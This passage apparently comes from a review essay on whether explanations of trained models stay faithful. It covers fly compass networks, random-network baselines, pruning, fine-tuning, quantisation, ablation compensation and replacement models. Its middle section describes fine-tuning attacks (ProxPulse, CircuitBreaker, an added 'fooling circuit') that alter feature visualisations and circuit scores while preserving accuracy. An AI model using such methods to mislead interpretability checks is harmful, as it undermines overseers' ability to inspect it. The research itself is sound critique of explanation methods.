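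The revision also covers terms that are zero in every state in the data. In the first version, Katende added such a term to Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields in empty space. The term depends on the divergence of the electric field, which is zero where there are no charges, so deleting it had no effect, and Katende concluded that it was inert and could be removed. According to the revised theorem, the term cannot be identified from these data. The difference matters when the divergence is not zero, because the term would then smooth it out over time, whereas the standard equations for empty space would leave it unchanged.

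### What the two versions claim

The first version reports exact recovery of the correct terms in noise-free simulations of a reaction equation, an advection-diffusion equation and Maxwell's equations. With 1% noise, recovery was only partial for the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

The results on real data are harder to assess because nobody knows the true equations. For tumour scans, the method kept diffusion and u², with sensitivity scores of 0.91 and 0.84, and dropped u, which scored 0.03. The first version calls these two terms the correct set, but a later comparison lists the method as having found three correct terms. Two analyses of temperatures in Uganda also gave different results for u. It was negligible in one, but the other, which used a different library and sample, kept it with a score of 0.79.

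The first version's proof that the method finds the right terms also has a gap. The method chooses coefficients that minimise the squared residual plus a penalty on their size. Setting every coefficient to zero makes both parts zero, so the procedure as stated selects no terms. Fixing the coefficient of u_t at 1, as the analyses of real data do, avoids this problem, but the proof no longer applies as written.

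| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What deletion shows | Which terms are causal | Which terms matter for a given library, set of experiments, measure of difference and tolerance |
| Uncertain cases | A term stays if its scores exceed the thresholds | The method abstains if numerical error could change the verdict |
| Finding the right terms | Guaranteed under conditions from sparse regression | Guaranteed if the first screening keeps every relevant term and the effects are clearly above or below the threshold |
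| Real data | The method recovers the governing dynamics | The results are diagnostics of a fitted model, not physical laws |

The revision also allows for trajectories that don't identify the full causal graph, as the rod shows. Researchers can also judge relevance by a particular quantity instead of the whole solution. In a perfectly insulated rod, for example, deleting diffusion changes the temperature at most points but not the total heat. These claims are much weaker and easier to defend than those of the first version.

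### A compass model that fails after a 1% change

Fruit flies track their heading with a circuit in which a bump of activity moves around a ring as the fly turns. The bump persists in darkness, so the circuit can hold a heading without visual input. Researchers have mapped the circuit's wiring in four flies, and such maps, called connectomes, now serve as the basis for neural network models.

Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, tested whether these models still hold when the wiring changes. They compared the four flies' maps and five alternative reconstructions of the same flies, made with different synapse detection, filtering or proofreading. On their main measure, switching the synapse detector for one fly changed its reconstructed wiring by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies. Some apparent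 differences between individuals may therefore be measurement error.

They then trained networks of 409 to 434 neurons, built from each fly's wiring map. The map fixed the connections, the number of synapses and whether each neuron excited or inhibited others. Training adjusted how the heading entered the network, how it was read out, and the gains, which scale the output of each neuron or cell type. The networks received a heading for five steps and then had to hold it for 40 steps. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3–1.6°, compared with 90° for guessing.

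When Yad and Nabila increased or decreased all the weights by 1%, the errors rose to 10–28°. With a 2% change, they rose to 21–51°.

A single neuron that excites itself is enough to see why. If its activity is h and its connection to itself has strength w, each update is

h ← ½h + ½wh

The networks update twice per step, so each step multiplies the activity h by ((1 + w)/2)². If w is exactly 1, the activity stays constant. After 40 steps, it falls to 67% of its initial value if w is 0.99 and grows to 149% if w is 1.01.

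In the full network, the same reasoning applies to a small shift of the bump along the ring. With a multiplier of 1, the bump stays wherever it is, so the network can hold any heading, which makes it a ring attractor. With a smaller multiplier, the bump slides back towards certain preferred headings, and with a larger one it moves further away. For each combination of fly and type of gain, the median multiplier of the trained networks was between 0.998 and 1.014. These values are close enough to 1 for a short test, but almost any change of weights moves them further from 1.

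Yad and Nabila therefore expected the networks to fail on another fly's wiring, and they did. Median errors for each pair of flies were 82–92°, about as bad as guessing. Networks trained on one fly also failed, with errors of 13–74°, on a reconstruction of the same fly that kept more of its weak connections. Rescaling all the weights by the best single factor barely helped.

Training with random changes to the weights, synapses and activity made the networks more robust but less accurate.

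| Noise level in training | Error on the original wiring | Error after reducing all weights by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6° | 67° |
| 0.25 | 7.9° | 46° |
| 0.5 | 11.7° | 25° |
| 1 | 21.4° | 22° |

The benefit for other wirings was limited. Between the two flies whose maps came from related reconstruction methods, the median error fell from 79° to 53° at noise level 0.5. For all other pairs, it stayed close to 90°.

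Refitting about 30 gains, one per cell type, helped more in some cases. For networks trained at noise level 0.5, it reduced the median error from 45° to 8° when only the filtering differed. With a different synapse detector, the error fell only from 83° to 61°, and with a different fly, from 88° to 57°.

### Whether the explanation is wrong or the system is delicate

How well the explanation does depends on what it is meant to explain. It does well if the target is the trained network and the claim is that the network works as a ring attractor. Of the 36 networks, 31 met Yad and Nabila's preregistered criteria for a ring attractor. Silencing one type of inhibitory neuron broke the ring in 26 of these 31 and increased the error in all 31. The theory of ring attractors also predicts that small changes to the weights will cause failure, so the explanation is correct and the network itself is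 fragile.

The trained network is less convincing as an explanation of the fly. Even if some of the measured differences between flies are errors, it is unlikely that every fly's connections are tuned to within 1%, so the real circuit probably has some source of stability that the networks lack. The real circuit is also less precise in darkness. In recordings from 15 flies, the mean squared change in the offset between bump and heading over 40 seconds was about eight times larger in darkness than with a bright visual cue. This is consistent with an imperfect memory that vision keeps correcting, although Yad and Nabila did not compare the flies' drift with that of their networks.

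The general idea of a ring attractor may still be right. Yad and Nabila cite Biswas and colleagues, who turned each of the four connectomes into an ideal ring attractor by rescaling a few cell types. In Woodward's terms, the ring is invariant under a change of wiring if researchers refit the gains each time, but the gains are not invariant.

The 1% test alone could not have shown which wiring was correct. In a pilot experiment, networks trained on randomly rewired versions of one fly's circuit were about as sensitive as those trained on its real wiring.

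### A faithful explanation of the wrong model

An explanation can thus be right about a model and wrong about the phenomenon the model represents. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this risk remains even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly. Their argument has the following steps:

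1. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes of the phenomenon.
2. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model.
3. Neither check looks at how the phenomenon works inside.
4. Two models can make the same predictions through different internal structures.
5. Both models can therefore be perfectly reliable and have perfectly faithful explanations, even if only one of them works as the phenomenon does.
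6. So reliability and faithfulness together cannot justify a claim about the structure of the phenomenon.

The spurious mediator from the first section illustrates this argument. Let its target system stand for nature, and suppose one model computes y directly from x while another computes it through m. Both predict y perfectly, but in a faithful explanation of the second model, y depends on m, which is not the case in nature. A scientist who happened to have the first model would reach the right conclusion only by luck, because reliability and faithfulness would look just as good with the second.

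Oh and Jin also discuss a real case, a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches. The explanations correctly showed this reliance, but the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

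Other shortcuts are harder to catch, because a feature such as the patient's position may be related to the diagnosis in every available dataset. If sick patients are never positioned like healthy ones, researchers cannot learn by collecting more data whether a network uses disease or posture, just as no permitted input could separate X1 from X2 in the earlier puzzle. They have to create the missing combination, for instance by X-raying every patient in the same position.

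One objection is that researchers can build causal knowledge into the model by choosing an architecture that allows only computations that pass through the right intermediate steps. A faithful explanation of the model should then also describe the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but reply that the knowledge then comes from the researchers' assumptions, not from reliability or faithfulness. They add that the constraint works only at the level of detail it specifies. The model may still carry out each step differently from nature, so a faithful explanation of how it carries out a step may not describe the phenomenon.

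This reply is convincing, but it supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. Few scientists would rely on reliability and faithfulness alone, and Oh and Jin agree that explanations can suggest hypotheses if other evidence supports them. Part of the dispute is also about what "reliable" should mean in the first step. If a reliable model also had to predict the results of interventions on the phenomenon, the two models of y would disagree as soon as someone changed m, but Oh and Jin count such experiments as outside evidence.

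The fly networks are an example of a constrained model. The connectome, which came from microscopy rather than training, determined which neurons were connected. It did not specify the gains, so training set them, and the resulting values let the network hold a heading almost perfectly with one fly's wiring but were useless with another's.

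## Changing the weights of trained networks

The fly compass networks failed when all their weights changed by 1%, but many trained networks tolerate much larger changes. Developers routinely fine-tune networks on new data, prune them by deleting parts, and quantise them by storing each weight with fewer bits. Researchers can use such changes to test whether an explanation changes when the mechanism is destroyed and stays the same when the mechanism is preserved. A network that behaves as before may still have a different mechanism, so preserved behaviour alone does not mean that the explanation should stay the same.

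### Explanations of networks with random weights

As Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018, saliency maps can still look plausible when a network's weights are random.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which (here 32) can be active at once. To score a feature, a language model first describes it after reading texts that activate it. The model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts are the ones that activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

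Heap and colleagues compared five versions of the Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- the model with all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix as before
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input and output)
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every word, even if the word has occurred before

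In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

One possible reason is that random layers pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the activations x are a mixture of sparse features z, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

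Wx = (WD)z

which is a different mixture of the same features. A feature that is active on the word "river" at the input can therefore still be active on "river" several random layers later. The description "active on the word river" is then true of the random network. The mistake would be to conclude that the network learned this feature.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models in the entropy of each feature's activation across different words. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature is active on a single word and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the randomised ones, whose features mostly responded to one word or a few. However, entropy was also high in the control, whose features had almost useless descriptions, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning.

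### Testing a finding against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper tried this on three linear probes.

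| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Better in all layers | Not significantly better in any layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better in all layers | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Coordinates of places from their names | Pythia-160M | Better in all layers | Significantly better in the final layers |

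For the place names, the randomised networks kept their trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Trained layers raised this figure slightly, whereas random layers lowered it to about 38% by the end of the network. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones, so this finding clearly held after the correction.

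After the correction, the sentiment finding no longer supports the claim that BERT's layers compute sentiment beyond what random layers already provide. This doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Words like "terrible" reveal a lot about a review, and random layers can preserve this information.

The appropriate comparison depends on the claim.

| Altered network | What it keeps | Question it answers |
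|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Did the finding require any training? |
| All layers random except the embeddings | Also what the model learned about individual words | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block reset | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the finding appear before or after this point in training? |
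| Random rotation of the activations | All information and all distances | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |

When researchers reset one block, later blocks receive signals that did not occur in training, so a change in those blocks may only reflect the disruption. An earlier checkpoint is most useful when it is known at what point in training the model acquired the ability being explained, because an explanation that looked the same before then probably does not explain the ability. A rotation should not change a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can undo it, but a claim about what a single neuron represents should no longer hold.

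Even two fully random networks can differ as baselines. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, models with randomly redrawn weights resembled trained models more than untrained models did, possibly because the redrawn weights had the same typical size as the trained weights.

Full randomisation destroys the network's behaviour along with its mechanisms, so anyone who checked the outputs would notice.

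### A circuit with all its parts and the opposite effect

Pruning damages a network more selectively. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and examined its best-known circuit. This circuit completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, like those in the earlier Pythia experiments. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", the next name should be "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some, called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

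In one version, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the neurons outside the attention heads, choosing those with the smallest incoming weights.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit heads present | 26 | 26 |
| Name movers' contribution to the preference for the correct name | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 17.7% |

The name movers still copied a name, but usually the wrong one. One of them directed 65% of its attention to the repeated name (John) and 5% to the correct one. An explanation that only lists heads is at fault here because it stays the same although the mechanism has changed. An explanation that includes the connections would do better, because the pathway from the heads that suppress the repeated name to the name movers was weaker in all twelve pruned models.

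Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that standard evaluations can miss such damage, but their evidence is limited. Anyone who tested the task would easily notice an accuracy of 17.7%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also rose from 11.5 to 74.6. But perplexity was a misleading way to rank the models, since removing 30% of the attention heads at random gave a worse perplexity (140.1) but a better accuracy (36.4%).

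The cause of the reversal is also unclear. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, but their method, as they describe it, removed the smallest.

### Changing the explanation while keeping the accuracy

The opposite experiment tries to change the explanation while preserving behaviour. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, did this for feature visualisation, which shows what a unit in an image network responds to. The method uses either the dataset images that activate the unit most or a synthetic image optimised to activate it.

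They fine-tuned pretrained networks to minimise

α × (fooling loss) + (1 − α) × (loss for departing from the original outputs)

where α sets the balance between the two aims. In their first attack, ProxPulse, the fooling loss is low if every channel (pattern detector) in a layer responds strongly to chosen target images and to all images very close to them. The 2024 preprint by Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky reports the following results with two target images.

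| Network and layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | 56.5% | 56.0% | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, fourth layer | 56.5% | 55.7% | −0.28 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% | 79.6% | −0.38 |

The rank correlation compares the order of images, ranked by how strongly a channel responds to them, before and after the attack. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is reversed. In both AlexNet layers, almost all the synthetic images turned into variations of a single pattern, and the dataset images that activated the channels most also changed.

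Circuits mostly survived ProxPulse. For these networks, a circuit consists of the kernels (small sets of weights that connect two channels) that matter most to one target channel. The method scores each weight w by

|w × ∂f/∂w|

where f is the target channel's activation, averages the scores within each kernel and keeps the highest-scoring kernels. In the example circuits, at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer remained after the attack. When Nanfack and colleagues rebuilt one circuit with only 30% of the kernels, the original visualisation returned. The attack had therefore worked mainly through kernels with low scores.

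They then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, which lowers the scores of the kernels that originally ranked highest while preserving the target channel's visualisation. They attacked ten circuits in each of three AlexNet layers, one at a time. Accuracy stayed about the same, but in the earlier layers the new ranking of kernels was only weakly correlated with the old one.

Attacking 30 circuits at once was less effective. Accuracy fell to 55.8%, and at least one circuit barely changed. The rank correlation was about 0.6, which means that about 80% of kernel pairs kept their order. The abstract of the 2026 version also gives a correlation of about 0.6, down from near-perfect.

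### When the changed explanation may be correct

The networks classify images about as well as before, but that does not show that all these changes are faults. Networks can be equally accurate and still give different outputs. Two networks with accuracies of 56.5% and 56.0% could both be right on as few as 12.5% of images. The penalty for departing from the original outputs makes such a large disagreement unlikely here, but even identical outputs could come from different mechanisms.

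The rank correlations suggest that some mechanisms did change. In AlexNet's fourth layer, only about 36% of image pairs kept their order, so the channels responded to different things than before and the new visualisations may well be correct. In the fifth layer, about 87% of pairs kept their order, so the new visualisations are a poor guide to how the channels respond to most images, although they may still correctly show what activates the channels most.

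*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) provides a cleaner case by adding a "fooling circuit" to an image network. With 99.49% accuracy, the circuit distinguishes natural images from the synthetic ones used in feature visualisation, and it changes the signal only for the synthetic ones. The visualisation can then show anything, even the Mona Lisa, while the network processes natural images essentially as before. Because the researchers built the circuit, they know that the mechanism for natural images stayed the same. The changed visualisation is therefore wrong if it is meant to explain how the network handles those images.

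CircuitBreaker is harder to judge because the fine-tuning may have rerouted the computation through other kernels, in which case the new circuit is correct, or it may have changed only the scores. There is some evidence of rerouting. When Nanfack and colleagues kept 60% of the kernels, the new circuits reproduced the target channels' original activations about as well as the old circuits had. But a circuit with 60% of the kernels may still contain many kernels from the old circuit.

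Removing kernels from the manipulated network would help settle the question.

| Effect of removing the old top kernels | Effect of removing the new top kernels | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The network rerouted the computation, and the new circuit is right |
| Large | Small | The scores are misleading, and the new circuit is wrong |
| Large | Large | Both sets matter, and neither circuit is complete |
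| Small | Small | The sets may back each other up, so one has to remove both at once |

Even then, removing the kernels shows only that they matter. Testing whether they still have the same function requires more specific interventions, such as copying in activations from other images.

Another approach is to start with a change that should not affect the explanation, such as the doubling and halving of weights in the XNOR network. This also works for a channel in AlexNet if one also doubles its bias. A method whose explanation changed would clearly be at fault. The kernel scores pass this test because doubling w halves ∂f/∂w, so their product stays the same.

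### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes behaviour as well, so we should expect some change in the circuit. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked circuits in Pythia-1.4B as it learned five kinds of maths problem. The model's accuracy at adding and subtracting numbers up to 100 rose from 47% to about 97%. At each checkpoint, they kept the 5% of connections with the highest importance scores.

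Connections changed two to three times as much as components, mostly in the middle layers, and the changes became smaller as training went on. A component with 20 connections in the circuit stays in it as long as one of them does, so a list of components is more stable than a list of connections. This may account for part of the difference.

Some evidence suggests that the changes in connections are meaningful. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the layers with the largest changes, accuracy on numbers up to 500 reached 70.6%, compared with 63.7% when they gave the same number of extra parameters to random layers. This supports the choice of layers but doesn't show that any particular connection matters.

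Circuit faithfulness was already 78% or higher before fine-tuning, when the model often got the answers wrong. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, including its mistakes. High faithfulness before and after training is therefore no evidence that the two circuits implement the same algorithm.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study that found more continuity. It tracked Pythia models over 300 billion words and word fragments of training. Individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. An explanation of the algorithm would therefore have remained correct even as a list of components became outdated.

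*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several results on training after the initial phase. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects. Lee and colleagues found that one method of training on human preferences left an earlier ability in place but taught the model to bypass it. In the second case, a researcher could still find and correctly describe the old circuit, but the description would no longer explain what the model does.

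The training method also affects how much of the original circuit survives. According to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of it than supervised fine-tuning did, when each was at its best on the new task.

These comparisons often measure the overlap between two lists of components or connections. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) finds that base models and their instruction-tuned versions share many of their top 5% of connections. It notes that overlap alone does not show that the connections do the same thing, so it also evaluates circuits from one version on the other.

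### Features and circuits after compression

Developers try to preserve a network's behaviour when they compress it, so compression should be a better test of whether explanations stay the same. Some coarse measures barely change. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that storing weights with 8 or 4 bits left the number of inactive neurons largely unchanged. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), the share of components in a circuit was only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points higher in four pruned vision transformers than in the unpruned models, when circuits had to match their networks equally well. But a network can keep the same number of inactive neurons, or circuits of the same size, and still compute its answers differently.

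In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied an existing sparse autoencoder to the activations of Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its two sets of activations on the same text had a correlation above 0.9. Rounding adds small errors to almost every weight, so this is close to a test of weight noise.

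| Bits per weight | Average error of the weights | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | +2.6% | 99% |
| 7 | 2% | −5.6% | 81% |
| 6 | 5% | +4.0% | 51% |
| 5 | 10% | +17.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 21% | +46.1% | 12% |

At 7 bits, the model became slightly better at predicting text, but almost a fifth of the features no longer met the standard. The improvement is hard to interpret because the model may not have been working normally even before the rounding. Its original perplexity was 459, or 46 with a method that gives it more context, and both are high for this model.

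How many features count as surviving also depends on the correlation threshold. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5, so the rounding degraded features without destroying them. In a smaller model, Pythia-70M, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the share of features that survived at 6 bits from 62% to 80%. Features with strong peak activations survived much more often than those with weak ones, which makes sense if rounding errors drown out weak signals.

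When Duan pruned the models to about the same perplexity as at 6 bits, mostly the same features degraded. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. According to Duan, it also found that a feature's survival does not necessarily predict its causal importance. Duan's experiments included no interventions, so a correlation of 0.7 shows that an old description fits the compressed model less well, but not whether the model now uses the feature differently. Removing the feature from both versions and comparing the effects on the output could test this.

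Different explanation methods can also disagree about how much compression changed a network. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) used LIME and Grad-CAM to map important image regions before and after 4-bit quantisation. LIME alters parts of the image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs, while Grad-CAM uses gradients.

| Network | Correlation of LIME maps | Correlation of Grad-CAM maps |
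|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-19 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

The explanations of DenseNet-161 barely changed. For MobileNet-V2, both methods were applied to the same two versions of the network, so the gap between 0.28 and 0.75 must come from the methods. They may be sensitive to different aspects of the network, or LIME's random sampling may add noise. Running LIME twice on the original MobileNet-V2 would show how much of the change is unrelated to the weights.

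## Interventions on components inside trained networks

Editing weights changes a network on every input. More often, researchers leave the weights alone and change one component's activity during a single run, by removing it or by replacing it with activity from another run. The result depends on how the rest of the network responds. A component that is mainly responsible for a behavior can seem unimportant because other components compensate for the change. The intervention can also activate a normally inactive part of the network, which makes a component with no role in the behavior seem important.

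### When other components take over

A small example shows how compensation hides a component's role. A main component m produces the output y, and a backup b steps in only when m is too small:

m = 4x, b = max(0, 3x − m), y = m + b

| Change at x = 1 | m | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| m removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| b removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main component supplies the whole output, but removing it lowers the output by only a quarter, and removing the backup changes nothing. An analyst who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters much. This backup is inactive until the main component fails, unlike the pathways in the overdetermined network described earlier, which both run at once.

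In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete sentences about two people. When they removed all three name movers, the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5% because eight other heads took over the copying.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. A layer's direct contribution to the answer was often a poor guide to the effect of removing it, because a later attention layer could compensate. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The effect appeared even though the model had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups to develop.

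Compensation can occur without a backup component. McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 that lowers the score of words that earlier components have already copied. Suppose an earlier head raises the score of "Mary" by 3 and this later head lowers it by 1. Removing the earlier head then lowers the score by only 2, because the later head has nothing left to suppress. This mechanism explained 39% of the compensation they measured on a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. Compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the effect of the removed head. One cause was the final normalisation step, which divides the network's state by its overall size. Removing a large contribution shrinks the state, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and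 have a larger effect.

One can measure what a component contributes in an ordinary run by removing it while holding the others at their original values. In the example, holding b at 0 shows that m contributes all 4 points. Predicting the effect of deleting the component requires letting the others change in response. Both numbers are valid, but an explanation should state which one it predicts.

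### When a patch activates a silent pathway

The opposite error occurs when researchers copy part of an activation vector from one run to another, a technique known as subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrated it with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit passes x on to the output. The first unit varies with x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and copy in values from a run on x = 5.

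| What we copy | h₁, h₂, h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The average of units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the average of the first two units rises from 0.5 to 2.5 while their difference stays at 1. This sets the silent unit to 2 and produces exactly the output for x = 5. The swap therefore succeeds, although neither unit contributes to the normal computation.

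Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models, in the task with two names and in factual recall. They also connected the problem to an older puzzle about fact editing, since a silent pathway would explain how researchers can often change a model's answer by editing a layer that does not seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) published a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and that the illusions seen in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The three-unit network itself illustrates the first point. The direction of the third unit is the sum of two perpendicular directions:

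(0, 0, 1) = ⅓(1, −1, 2) + ⅓(−1, 1, 1)

Moving the hidden state along (1, −1, 2) changes y by 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0, so this direction is disconnected. It tracks x but doesn't affect the output. The direction (−1, 1, 1) is silent because its dot product with the state is always −x + 0 + x = 0, though moving the state along it would change the output. The correct explanation thus also combines a disconnected direction with a silent one.

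So whether a direction counts as silent depends on the axes we choose. In layers that apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, the neurons are a natural choice. On those axes, copying into the third unit leaves every unit within its normal range, but copying the average does not. Other parts of a transformer have no natural axes. The reply is a sound objection to the general definition, but the practical problem remains. Liu and Chen's planted pathways and the parasitic maps in pretrained models, both described earlier, show that a trained map can rely on directions that the normal computation does not use in the way the map suggests.

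### Checking a replacement model against the original

Researchers can rebuild much of a network from readable parts instead of intervening on one variable at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer language model. They replaced the MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately, with transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing activations. The result, called a replacement model, is an explanation of the original network that is detailed enough to run as a model itself.

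The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly on that prompt, so the match doesn't show whether the mechanisms are the same.

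From this adjusted model they draw a graph of how strongly each active feature influences the others, and test it against the original network:

1. Pick a feature in the graph and read off its predicted influence on each later feature.
2. Remove that feature's contribution in the original network.
3. Measure how much the activation of each later feature changes.
4. Compare the ranking of predicted influences with the ranking of actual changes.

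Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1 [schnell], a text-to-image model. Each of their graphs explains one target feature. They removed each graph's 30 most influential features from the original network, one at a time, and recorded the effect on the other 29, which gives 870 pairs per graph.

| Type of target feature | Graphs | Share of the target's input that readable features account for | Mean rank correlation | Range |
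|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 46% | 0.68 | 0.35–0.90 |
| Text | 35 | 84% | 0.55 | 0.32–0.73 |

The graphs for text features account for more of the target's input but predict the ranking of effects less well. A graph can therefore account for almost all of the target's input on an ordinary run and still predict the effects of an intervention only moderately well. Predicted and actual effects disagreed mostly for weak and moderate influences, where pairs with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effect. The strongest influences were easier to predict.

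A correlation of about 0.7 is real evidence, since the original network could have responded quite differently. But the test is lenient. Both studies compare absolute values, so a graph that confused every excitation with an inhibition would get the same score. A ranking also ignores the size of the effects. Mazur and colleagues note that their targets came from their own case studies and are not an independent sample. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a graph's direct links are nearly certain to pass if attention stays frozen, so the informative test is whether indirect effects also appear.

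Compensation can also go undetected. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive components might correct for a removed feature, and present the correlation as an estimate of how often this makes a prediction wrong. However, their procedure fixes the MLP outputs from the feature's own layer through two layers later, so it can reveal compensation by MLPs only in later layers.

A stricter test makes the same change in the replacement and original networks, then compares their complete internal states. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Even with ideal rescaling, this leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared change unexplained. The errors grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the change. Larger transcoders imitated the original's outputs better but were slightly less faithful by this measure.

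Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless confirmed many specific mechanisms qualitatively, for instance by suppressing a group of features and watching the predicted word change. To get a clear effect, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, although a feature's normal activation is never below zero. They suspect this is necessary because each feature captures only part of a mechanism. That is plausible, but values this far outside the normal range could also change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

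### The same outputs by a different mechanism

The errors in these tests might come from imperfect training. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows that a transcoder can also learn the wrong mechanism because the training objective favours it. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two units per input:

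|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder finds these units. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data, with its first three values equal to 1 and the rest 0. When about 5% of the data consisted of this input, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised the whole input and produced the whole answer at once. The original layer has no such feature.

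The cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive. On the repeated input, the correct mechanism needs three active features, while memorising the input needs only one. Suppose the memorised feature is

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and adds f to each of the first three outputs, while the other features stay off near this input. If all three inputs are 1, then f is 1 and the outputs are correct. Now lower the third input to 0.9. The original layer gives 1, 1 and 0.9, but the transcoder gives 0.9 three times, because each output now depends on all three inputs.

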